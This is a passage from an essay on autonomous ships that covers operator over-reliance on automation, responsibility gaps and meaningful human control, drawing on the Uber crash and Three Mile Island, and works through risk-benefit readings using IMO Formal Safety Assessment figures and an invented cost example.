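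This habit can develop because bad proposals are rare. If software proposes a wrong manoeuvre once in a thousand times and an operator receives ten proposals per shift, the operator will work a hundred shifts on average before receiving a bad one. Until then, every proposal the operator checks turns out to be right, so careful checking comes to seem unnecessary.

Arholm reviews several experiments on how people rely on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants an automated aid for a simulated flight task and taught them not to trust it completely. They relied on it even when it failed, and did worse overall than participants without the aid. Riley found that pilots were more prone to this over-reliance than students, even in a task unrelated to flying, so hiring experienced people may not solve the problem. In a maritime study of twelve people by Pazouki and colleagues,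 the automation failed without triggering an alarm, and all but one of the participants without specific training missed the failure.

Time pressure makes rubber-stamping more likely. In the budget above, an operator who approves the software's proposal without checking it can skip most of the 110 seconds set aside for understanding the situation and deciding, but one who refuses has to find an alternative in the time left. If the operator is already late, approving may be the reasonable choice.

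If the software is better than the operator at avoiding collisions, an operator who approves everything it proposes will do less harm than one who often interferes. But the company then can't count the operator's approval as a safety check. It could test whether operators catch the software's mistakes by inserting faulty proposals into simulator training and counting how many they reject.

### What the operator cannot feel

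Seafarers use the term "ship sense" for the feel of a vessel they get from being on board. An officer on the bridge can notice the vibration of a damaged propeller, the lean of the ship in a hard turn or the change in motion when waves start to come from a different direction. They may hear another ship's horn before they see the ship. They notice these things even while looking at something else. An operator ashore can get the same information only through a display or a loudspeaker, and only if the ship has a sensor for it.

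Schmitz and Braun interviewed potential operators of an autonomous underwater vehicle. One doubted that automation could cope with conditions such as the edge of a strong current, because it can act only on what it can measure. Another worried about delay, and said that two seconds could be enough to cause a collision in a canal.

Even a partial view from the ship can change what an operator does. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in a Norwegian bridge simulator in which an operator first had only radar information, then radar and a camera with a limited view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre and slowed down before turning sharply. The operator said the full view from a bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

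Sending everything ashore as a remedy could give the operator too much information. When Porathe and colleagues asked six bridge officers what a control centre would need to show, they arrived at 165 items. Arholm warns that displaying all of them could overload the operator, and also reports that an attempt by Man and colleagues to copy a ship's bridge in a control centre did not work well.

The loss of ship sense may partly explain why licensed navigators did no better than gamers in the ferry experiment. A simulator with a joystick gives experienced navigators little chance to use what they have learned on board. But the task was also short and simple, and knowledge of the sea might help more in a storm or a crowded shipping lane.

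### What improves performance

The clearest gains in the ferry experiment came from simple changes: warning participants and giving them fewer ferries to watch. When they had 20 seconds and three ferries, a warning raised the share who took over in time from 0% to 75%. With one ferry, it raised the share from 75% to 100%. Averaged over all combinations of time and warning, participants failed to take over in time in 31% of cases with three ferries and 6% with one, although lighter traffic in the one-ferry cases probably accounts for part of the difference.

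A warning can also come from a person. Wróbel and colleagues asked captains about the most stressful time they had been called to the bridge. Of the 37 who answered, 27 said the officer on watch had handed over effectively, but only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment. An officer can explain what has been tried and what seems odd. A control centre could keep some of this advantage by having one person watch the ships and brief a second who takes control, but it would need more staff.

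Designers have also tried to make the software's decisions easier to understand, an approach known as transparency. The display might show which ships the software has detected, which manoeuvre it plans and why. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of a collision-avoidance system. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they took longer to understand displays that included the system's reasoning. The extra time matters little on the open ocean but may be too long when an operator has only a minute to act.

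Other results are more mixed. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of explanation on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the explanations did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A persuasive explanation may therefore encourage operators to approve the system's decisions without checking them, which the explanation is meant to prevent.

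Much of this research also leaves out the time limit. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants accept or decline a manoeuvre after studying explanations of why the system chose it over the alternatives. The experimenters remind them that the situation is urgent but do not test how quickly they react. Such a study can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether they could use it quickly enough during a takeover.

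Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the amount of explanation to the risk and the operator's workload. In an emergency, the display might show only the danger and the available manoeuvres, and give the full reasoning later. This fits the evidence on reading time, but it is still a proposal, and a display that changes its layout in an emergency could confuse people.

### What operators say about trust

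To trust the underwater vehicle, the people Schmitz and Braun interviewed wanted to understand how it reached its decisions and to know its weak points. They asked for backup systems for propulsion and navigation, and for proof from tests or years of use in other vehicles. They also judged the people behind it, and one wanted to be able to call the design team at any hour. Another would lose trust in the vehicle if it made one mistake a week.

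Many interviewees still wanted to make the final decision. One compared the vehicle to a ship whose engine is losing oil pressure. The alarm warns that the engine will break down, but the officer can keep it running to avoid hitting the shore. This interviewee thought an operator should likewise be able to override the vehicle, even if that destroyed it. A few interviewees regarded even alerts and recommendations as interference in their decisions, because the choice of what to display can narrow the options a person considers.

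Schmitz and Braun distinguish well-founded from unfounded trust. In their account, a system deserves trust if it performs its task dependably and well and serves the aims of the person relying on it. They suggest that the vehicle could display a confidence level for its own abilities, so that operators know which tasks to leave to it. They also found that people were more willing to hand over control if they still felt that they had made the decision themselves. This may help a company win acceptance for its vehicles, but feeling in control does not give an operator more time to act.

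Even well-founded trust can make operators less watchful. Arholm cites work by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, who found that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely people are to notice when it fails. The interviewees' demand for a very reliable vehicle is reasonable, but meeting it will probably make them worse at catching its rare mistakes. A company therefore can't rely on an operator's vigilance as its main protection against those mistakes.

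## Who is responsible when control is thin or impossible?

If a company can't rely on its operators to catch the software's rare mistakes, some of those mistakes will cause harm that no operator had a real chance to prevent. The victims will still want to know who is responsible. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame for a harm seems fitting but no person had enough control to deserve it.

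### How a responsibility gap arises

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

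Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this, and society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to judge the ground ahead. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that they gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and free of errors, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.

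The second loss is more troubling than the first, even though nobody did anything wrong in either case. This seems to be because a decision led to it, and people expect somebody to answer for a decision.

Matthias thinks such cases will multiply because of how engineers build learning machines. A programmer can check every line of a program they wrote, but a neural network stores its knowledge across many numerical weights, so engineers can only test it by observing what it does. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, the tests go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because the machine learns by making them. Matthias thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic and concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap.

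A shipping company can at least narrow the responsibility gap. Before the voyage, it can turn off the software's learning and test the exact version that will sail. Testing won't reveal every fault, but the company can find out how the software typically fails and take responsibility for those failures.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that the programmers aren't to blame, since they may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they control a truly autonomous machine no more than parents control their grown children. Commanders are responsible when their artillery misses because they accepted that risk, but Sparrow thinks this reasoning fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense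 either, because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that someone must be answerable for every death in war, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

Sparrow's argument applies only partly to merchant ships. It depends on what armies owe to the people they decide to kill, and a shipping company that causes an accident has not decided to kill anyone. Sparrow also accepts that the autonomous weapons of the time were still similar to artillery, and so is a ship with known weaknesses. If the owner knows that the software sometimes misjudges small boats and sends the ship out anyway, the owner has taken a known risk and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

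### The Uber crash

The usual example of a responsibility gap is a road accident. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

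The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then more than 110 metres away, roughly twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Fortune (2019), the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do so. The company had switched off the car manufacturer's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards a phone until about one second before the impact.

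Several people could have prevented this death, so the difficulty is how to divide the responsibility between them. Albrecht and colleagues cite it as a case in which neither the operator nor the designers seem to have had enough control to be responsible. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's managers had even more control. According to Streetsblog USA, they had cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one five months earlier, and the team had no formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

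### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that a nearly powerless person takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Plant managers had known for weeks about the faulty filters that started the trouble. Newspapers still blamed "human error". The official inquiry described problems throughout the plant, but even it contrasted human failures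 with equipment that was good enough.

The Uber operator fits the description only partly. The operator had some control and chose to look at a phone. But long inattention is also a typical effect of supervising automation that nearly always works, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little about it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing to the crash. The NTSB does not assign blame, although "probable cause" can sound like a verdict. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber, so the operator may have carried far more than their share of the blame, despite being at fault.

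A shipping company could create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. It might state in its manual that the operator is responsible for the ship at all times, while assigning that operator three ships. If two of them raise an alarm at once and one collides, the records will show that a qualified person was in charge and did not act. Worry about a responsibility gap makes this more likely, because the easiest way to fill the gap on paper is to name whoever is on duty.

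### The argument against relying on meaningful human control

Albrecht and colleagues, three of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, doubt that meaningful human control can solve the problem for highly autonomous vessels. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only meaningful human control closes responsibility gaps.
2. Meaningful human control requires a qualified person to take part in all the ethically weighty decisions the system makes.
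3. Communication at sea, and especially under water, often prevents this.
4. High autonomy is valuable because it removes the person from the task, so bringing the person back gives up the advantage.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. The right response, in their view, depends on the ethical stakes. Where a responsibility gap would be unacceptable, as they suggest it may be for weapons, highly autonomous systems are unjustified, and people should instead use software that supports their decisions or takes over non-critical parts of the work. Where the stakes are lower and a vessel's operator can clearly demonstrate that the vessel is safe enough, other kinds of governance can replace meaningful human control. They quote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which call for more testing and stricter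 governance where people can exercise less oversight.

The argument depends largely on the second premise, which implies that a person in the loop can have meaningful control, that a person on the loop can have it in less sensitive settings, and that a person who is only in command cannot have it.

### Does control require a part in every weighty decision?

Albrecht and colleagues want the operator close enough to each decision to be genuinely responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is less demanding, since it requires one person who both understands the system and answers for it, and that person can be far from the outcome in space and time.

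Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test the tracing condition on a proposal by Roorda, who writes about military targeting. Roorda argues that commanders can control an autonomous weapon without an operator at the moment of attack if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Either they use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, or they knowingly use it elsewhere and are culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work this way but doubt that a procedure is enough. The commander would also have to judge whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether anyone could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A commander who follows the procedure without being able to judge these things does not satisfy the tracing condition.

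So the second premise is too strong, though it is partly right. An earlier decision gives people control only over the kinds of events they could foresee. In the fishing boat example, a manager who knew the software's limits could control whether the ship was likely to tear a net, but not which net. That control is enough to make the manager responsible for the damage. If the ship fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect, the manager's earlier decision is a much weaker basis for deciding who is responsible.

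### Directives written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes how someone might exercise control beforehand. In an "advance control directive", a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact and nobody can intervene. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they later become unable to decide.

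The commander first works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. The simulation speeds up slow undersea missions so that the commander can follow weeks of the vehicle's decisions without losing concentration. The directive then sets out what the vehicle can do, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It also specifies who is responsible for which functions, how people will recover a damaged vehicle and what records the vehicle must keep. It must also cover failures to act. For example, Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help people on a stranded vessel nearby if doing so would reveal its own position.

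Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that such documents in medicine, called advance care directives, have not been linked to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that a machine's position on the agreement will not change.

This reply works better for survey vehicles than for the weapons Devitt mainly has in mind, because weapons face an enemy who tries to create situations the commander did not plan for. The quality of the directive still depends on what its author knows. Devitt points out that a commander who received incomplete information can't be fully responsible for what they authorised. The same would apply to a mission planner whose supplier had concealed a fault.

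### Control by a whole organisation

Ekelhof looks for control in an organisation's whole decision process. On this view, the last person to act before the weapon is used may control very little, but many others have already chosen the target, estimated the damage and set the limits of the operation.

Devitt describes Australia's system of control for autonomous weapons as a series of stages. It starts with law, policy and design, followed by testing and certification. The government and the military then give guidance, before separate decisions to deploy the weapon and to use it. Officials can review any stage afterwards. A shipping company has similar stages, from the shipyard's design to the fleet manager's approval of a route.

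Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. This suits shipping less well. Army officers have a common superior who can assign duties and demand an explanation, whereas a crewless cargo ship may have an owner in one country, a management company in another and a software supplier in a third, none of which gives orders to the others. Each company can blame the others, because it is harder to say who is responsible when tasks are spread over many people and machines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains.

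Contracts can replace some of the missing hierarchy if they require the supplier to disclose the system's known limits and name one person who must understand the whole operation and can refuse to start it. Without such a person, an organisation may fail the tracing condition even if it has made hundreds of careful decisions.

### Is meaningful human control the only remedy?

The first premise of Albrecht and colleagues, that only meaningful human control closes responsibility gaps, depends on what "meaningful human control" means. If it can include control through design, directives and organisation, the premise is fairly plausible, but control no longer requires taking part in every weighty decision. If it means taking part in those decisions, the second premise is true by definition, but the other forms of control become other possible ways to close the gaps, which makes the first premise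 less plausible. The argument needs both premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that supports both.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a further alternative that does not require control. Under "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. A shipping executive could make the same promise. This differs from a moral crumple zone because the person volunteers and is powerful enough to refuse. Victims would know whom to approach, and the executive would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before signing.

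But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If an executive signed after careful inquiry and the ship then failed in a way nobody could have predicted, it would be fair to demand an explanation and a remedy from them, but resentment would seem misplaced. The proposal ensures that someone is answerable but leaves the question of fault open.

### How far signals reach

The third premise is strongest under water. Water absorbs radio waves so quickly that radio is generally useless there, as Albrecht and colleagues explain. Without a cable, a submerged vehicle usually has to rely on sound, which travels far but slowly.

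Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message to an underwater vehicle 30 kilometres from its support ship takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 20. Acoustic links also carry little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte sonar image takes more than 13 minutes to send. An operator using this link could decide whether the vehicle should survey another area, but could not steer it around a rock.

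The premise that control is thin or impossible is weaker for surface ships. Albrecht and colleagues mention low bandwidth at sea and the loss of ship sense, but they grant that operators without ship sense may still be able to intervene meaningfully, though less safely. In the takeover budget worked out earlier, sending the command took far less time than understanding the situation. For a surface ship with a working satellite link, limited attention is usually a bigger obstacle than limited bandwidth.

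### Does a human operator defeat the purpose?

Matthias anticipated the fourth premise with the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. A rule could require a specialist to check every diagnosis, but if a specialist were available, nobody would need the machine.

Albrecht and colleagues apply this reasoning to ships. They say that meaningful human control no longer applies wherever removing the operators is an advantage in itself. An operator who can veto an otherwise autonomous ship's decisions either slows the ship down to judge them properly or approves them too quickly for the approval to be meaningful.

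Taking the crew off a cargo ship is a separate step from taking people out of its decisions. Removing the crew protects them from storms, machinery and pirates, and they remain protected if one of them supervises the ship from an office. Taking people out of the decisions is useful only where a vessel must react faster than a person can or go where no signal reaches. A company may also want to save on wages by giving one operator many ships. This conflicts with meaningful control, but the company can give up part of the saving and still keep its crew out of danger.

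The premise therefore holds for the vessels that gain most from acting alone. An underwater vehicle on a long mission is the clearest example.

### Three weeks under the ice

Suppose a large research vehicle spends three weeks mapping the seabed beneath Arctic ice, without any contact. It can't surface to check its position by satellite, so it estimates it from its own speed and heading, with an error that grows by up to 0.1% of the distance travelled. The planner has programmed the vehicle to stay one kilometre away from instruments that another institute has anchored to the seabed. In the third week the vehicle hits them and destroys a year of measurements.

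At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle covers about 130 kilometres a day. Its position error can exceed one kilometre after about eight days and reach 2.7 kilometres by the end of the mission. If the planner knew that the error could be 0.1% of the distance travelled, the collision was foreseeable, and the planner is responsible for leaving too small a margin. If the manufacturer had advertised 0.01%, the planner would have calculated a possible error of only 270 metres after three weeks, so the margin would have been reasonable and the manufacturer would be responsible. There is no responsibility gap in either case, even though nobody could have intervened.

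Suppose instead that the vehicle navigates perfectly but is allowed to adjust its own route to save energy. It learns that the current is weaker near the instruments. An interaction between two pieces of software, which months of competent testing had not revealed, then causes it to start cutting across the forbidden zone. The planner approved the learning function and can be asked why. But it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame for this collision, so a gap in responsibility may remain.

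Live supervision, whether in the loop or on the loop, is impossible throughout the mission. An advance directive is still possible, and it matters more than usual because the vehicle can't get new instructions on the way. It should specify what the vehicle must do if its position becomes too uncertain, such as returning early, and whether it may learn during the mission. An organisation can still exercise control through its decision process if one person understands the whole plan. The tracing condition also still applies, and shows whether the directive and the process provide real control. The blank check still makes someone answerable for the loss, but some causes of loss remain unforeseeable.

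If the vehicle never comes back, its log is lost with it. The institute should therefore keep the mission plan, the test results and an exact copy of the software ashore, so that investigators can at least reconstruct what people knew when they approved the mission.

Albrecht and colleagues are right that nobody controls the vehicle's individual decisions under these conditions, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible for the mission. Their own conclusion would allow the survey if the institute could show that the risk was low, since few people are likely to be near the vehicle. In a busy harbour, an unforeseen failure could kill someone and a directive would have to anticipate far more, so the same vehicle would need either a person who can intervene or much stronger evidence that it was safe.

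### Strict liability

The institute that lost its instruments needs money to replace them, whoever was at fault. Under strict liability, whoever runs an activity or sells a product must pay for certain harms it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause but not anyone's negligence. Shipping already has strict liability for oil spills from tankers, where the owner generally pays up to a limit and must carry insurance. Liability for collisions between ships, however, usually depends on fault.

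Strict liability has clear advantages for autonomous vessels. Victims would not have to search the software for a mistake that may not exist. The cost would fall on a company that profits from the vessel and can buy insurance, so there would be less temptation to blame an operator. The company would also have a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a better navigation system cost €50,000 a year and reduced the yearly chance of a €2 million accident from 5% to 1%. It would reduce accident losses by an average of €80,000 a year, so it would be worth buying even if no court would have found the company negligent for keeping the old system.

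Paying compensation does not establish whether anyone did wrong, so a careless company and a careful one may pay the same amount for the same accident. A rich company might treat compensation as a running cost and leave a known fault in place. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to fix faults unless the insurer charges more for poor safety. Some harms also have no obvious claimant, such as damage to marine life in waters that belong to no country.

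The victims may want more than money. Sparrow writes that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The family of a kayaker killed by an autonomous ferry could reasonably ask the same of the ferry company. They would not learn from an insurance payout whether somebody knew about the danger, or why that person decided the ferry should run.

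## What does it mean for risks not to exceed benefits?

Anyone who decides that a ferry should run despite a known danger needs a standard for how much danger its benefits can justify. The risk-benefit principle, which requires that risks not exceed benefits, is meant to supply one. But it doesn't specify what to compare the vessel with, whose risks to count, or whether a gain for one person can make up for danger to another. Depending on how one answers these questions, the principle has at least four readings, and a ship can satisfy some of them but not others.

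Here, risk means expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. If a ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills two people, the expected harm is 0.002 deaths a year.

### Four readings

On the broadest reading, **expected benefit must at least equal expected harm**:

p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … ≥ p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of one possible outcome, b₁ is the total benefit to everyone if it happens, and h₁ is the total harm. The other terms are the same quantities for the other outcomes. Benefits and harms need a common unit, usually money. The answer also depends on what the harbour ferry is compared with, which could be a crewed ferry or no ferry at all.

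**Equivalent safety** leaves benefits out. An autonomous ship must be at least as safe as a comparable crewed ship:

A ≤ C

A is the expected number of deaths per year from the autonomous ship, and C is the expected number from the crewed one.

British safety law favours a different rule, under which an owner must keep reducing the risk until it is **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP). In its simplest form, the owner may leave out a safety measure only if

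K > V × D

K is the cost of the measure, D is the average number of deaths it would prevent, and V is the most the owner has to spend to prevent one death. British regulators are stricter and expect the owner to adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The rule also needs a maximum level of risk, because otherwise a very dangerous ship would pass if every improvement were expensive.

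The most demanding reading is that the ship must leave **no group worse off**:

A₁ ≤ C₁, A₂ ≤ C₂, and so on for every group

A₁ is the expected number of deaths in one group, such as the crew, with the autonomous ship, and C₁ is the expected number with the crewed ship. A₂ and C₂ are the corresponding numbers for another group, such as people in fishing boats.

### An invented example

Suppose a company replaces a cargo ship's crew of 12 with a crew of two and navigation software. Each person on board has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work in a given year, before and after the change (all figures are invented). The software is worse than the old crew at noticing small boats, so the danger to other seafarers rises.

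| Expected deaths per year | Crew of 12 | Crew of 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on board | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | −0.0010 |
| Other seafarers | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | +0.0005 |
| **Total** | **0.0016** | **0.0011** | **−0.0005** |

The total falls by almost a third, while the risk to outsiders more than doubles. Suppose also that the company saves US$150,000 a year after paying for the software and the staff ashore. It has turned down a thermal camera that would cost US$50,000 over 25 years and cut the risk to other seafarers from 0.0009 to 0.0005.

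| Reading | Does the ship pass? |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit at least equals expected harm | Yes, compared with the crewed ship, unless the loss of ten jobs outweighs the savings and the lower death toll |
| Equivalent safety | Yes if the regulator counts all deaths, no if it counts only deaths among other seafarers |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Only if the company can justify leaving out the camera |
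| No group worse off | No |

The camera would prevent 0.0004 deaths a year, or 0.01 over 25 years, at a cost of US$5 million per death prevented. Whether the company has to buy it depends on V. Even with the camera, the ship would fail the last reading, because other seafarers would still be in more danger than they were with the old crew.

### As safe as which ship?

Shipping already uses a standard of equivalent safety. India Shipping News reports that, for most alternative fuels, designers must document that a ship is as safe as a conventionally fuelled one until binding rules are in place. For autonomous ships, participants call for an "equivalent or better safety level" in their notes from the *MASS 2020 Workshop* (2020). *The Vagueness of COLREG versus Collision Avoidance Techniques* (2022), a review of collision-avoidance software, says that people must perceive autonomous ships as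 at least as safe as crewed ones for the ships to be accepted and certified. However, a company could improve perceived safety through good publicity alone, without making its ships safer.

Whether a ship meets the standard can depend on how the regulator measures safety. Counting all deaths gives a ship with a small crew a large advantage, because fewer people on board can die. In the example, a ship with nobody on board could kill other seafarers four times as often as the crewed ship did and still match the crewed ship's total of 0.0016. A regulator who wants the software to navigate as well as a human crew therefore has to compare the danger to people outside the ship separately.

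The comparison also depends on whether risk is measured per ship or per amount of cargo moved. If the company replaced one large crewed ship with two smaller autonomous ones, each causing 0.0011 expected deaths a year, each ship would be safer than the old one. But moving the same cargo would cause 0.0022 expected deaths a year instead of 0.0016.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, suggest that some people may accept autonomous systems only if they are much safer than humans. One reason is that a person facing a collision has to decide under extreme stress, so others rarely blame them for choosing wrongly. Engineers choose the system's response months earlier in an office, so the public may expect a better decision from them.

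Some autonomous vessels have no crewed equivalent to compare them with. Menon and Alexander describe a similar case in medicine, where a system is used in a remote region without doctors and the alternative is no treatment. A vehicle that surveys the seabed under Arctic ice may likewise have no crewed alternative. If so, the institute can't ask whether the vehicle is as safe as a crewed vessel, and has to ask whether the survey is worth its risks.

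### How IMO weighs safety against cost

IMO's procedure for this kind of weighing is called Formal Safety Assessment. According to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), the procedure began with a British submission in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002. Analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, look for ways to reduce them, compare the costs and benefits of each option, and recommend what IMO should do. IMO uses the procedure to help write rules for types of ship, not to decide whether a particular company may operate a particular ship, but a company can use the same calculations.

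The guidelines limit the risk to each individual. They treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a crew member, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a passenger or a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is negligible for anyone. Between these limits, the ALARP rule applies. IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) gives the formula for a person's risk:

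individual risk = F × P × E

F is how often the accident happens per year, P is the probability that it kills this person if they are exposed to it, and E is the share of the time they are exposed. If a ship has a serious accident once in 100 years, the accident has a 2% chance of killing a given sailor on board, and the sailor is on board for half the year, the sailor's annual risk is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. This is the crew's risk in the example, and it is well below the ceiling.

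The limits protect outsiders less than they appear to, because an analyst who studies one ship at a time would miss the combined risk from many ships. If 300 people fish in the ship's waters and share the danger equally, each has a yearly risk of 3 in a million from the ship with two crew. If 40 such ships use those waters, each fisher's yearly risk is 1.2 in 10,000, which is over the ceiling for the public. With 40 conventionally crewed ships, the risk would be about half the ceiling.

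A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. Analysts usually set it with a method that Norway proposed to IMO in 2000. They start with the deaths that society tolerates for a given economic output, and then require accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. Suppose one worker dies for every US$1 billion that an economy produces. A ship that earns US$5 million a year would then have an allowance of 0.005 deaths a year. If its worst possible accident would kill 12 people, this allowance permits accidents with ten or more deaths about once in 6,200 years of operation. Analysts treat risks ten times higher as intolerable and risks ten times lower as negligible. A ship that earns more gets a larger allowance, so the limit takes benefits into account.

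### The price of preventing a death

For risks between the limits, analysts calculate what each safety measure costs per death it prevents. They use two versions:

gross cost of averting a fatality = ΔCost ÷ ΔRisk

net cost of averting a fatality = (ΔCost − ΔEconomic benefit) ÷ ΔRisk

ΔCost is what the measure adds to the ship's costs, ΔRisk is the average number of deaths it prevents, and ΔEconomic benefit is any money it saves, for example by preventing damage. The camera's gross cost is US$5 million per death averted. If it also prevented US$25,000 in damage from hull scrapes over its life, its net cost would be US$2.5 million per death averted.

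For years the guidelines used a threshold of US$3 million, under which the camera fails the gross test and passes the net one. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed a threshold of US$8.7 million, based on 2019 data, under which the camera would pass both. DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, a summary by a company that certifies ships, reports that the committee agreed on an updated threshold in December 2024 but does not state the amount. IACS reports that IMO's environment committee approved the same revision of the guidelines. The 2024 proposal describes the values as illustrative and expects analysts to state which ones they use.

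Germany and IACS recommend trying the gross version first, because estimates of economic benefit add further uncertainty. They also point out that ranking measures by these ratios favours those that reduce risk only slightly. A US$100 warning sign that prevents 0.0001 deaths over the ship's life costs US$1 million per death averted. It ranks above the camera, although the camera prevents a hundred times as many deaths.

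Even the higher threshold justifies little spending on a ship like this one. Removing all danger to other seafarers would be worth 0.0009 × US$8.7 million, or about US$7,800 a year. The smaller crew saves the company almost twenty times that amount. If analysts treat the smaller crew itself as a safety measure, it passes at any threshold because it reduces both costs and total deaths, and the calculation doesn't show that the other seafarers are worse off.

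### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed the best-known objections to adding up risks and benefits across people. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), he distinguishes collective weighing, which compares everyone's risks with everyone's benefits, from individual weighing, which compares each person's risks with that same person's benefits. Collective weighing works only if a gain to one person can cancel a loss to another. In *Philosophical Problems in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2007), Hansson argues that cost-benefit analysis requires this assumption and that the assumption is morally questionable.

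Weighing risks and benefits for each person changes the verdict on the ship with two crew. The fishers bear more risk and get little in return beyond slightly cheaper goods. The ten sailors who leave may lose too. Each avoids a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, worth US$870 a year at the proposed threshold, but few would consider this a good exchange if they also lost a job that pays US$40,000 a year and couldn't find another. If they find work on fishing boats, which are more dangerous, deaths may not fall at all.

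Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, distinguish between the people who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make decisions about it. They are most concerned about cases where the decision-makers benefit from a risk that other people bear. The example is such a case, because the company chose to do without the camera and keeps the savings.

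The fishers have not agreed to any of this either. They may not know that a passing ship has only two people on board, and so may not realise they should keep further away. Menon and Alexander make a similar point about military systems, where civilians may not know that an autonomous system is in use.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, however. A patient who refuses treatment usually decides only for themselves, whereas a port could not operate if every kayaker could veto every ship. Hansson accepts this and proposes a compromise in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being allowed to drive.

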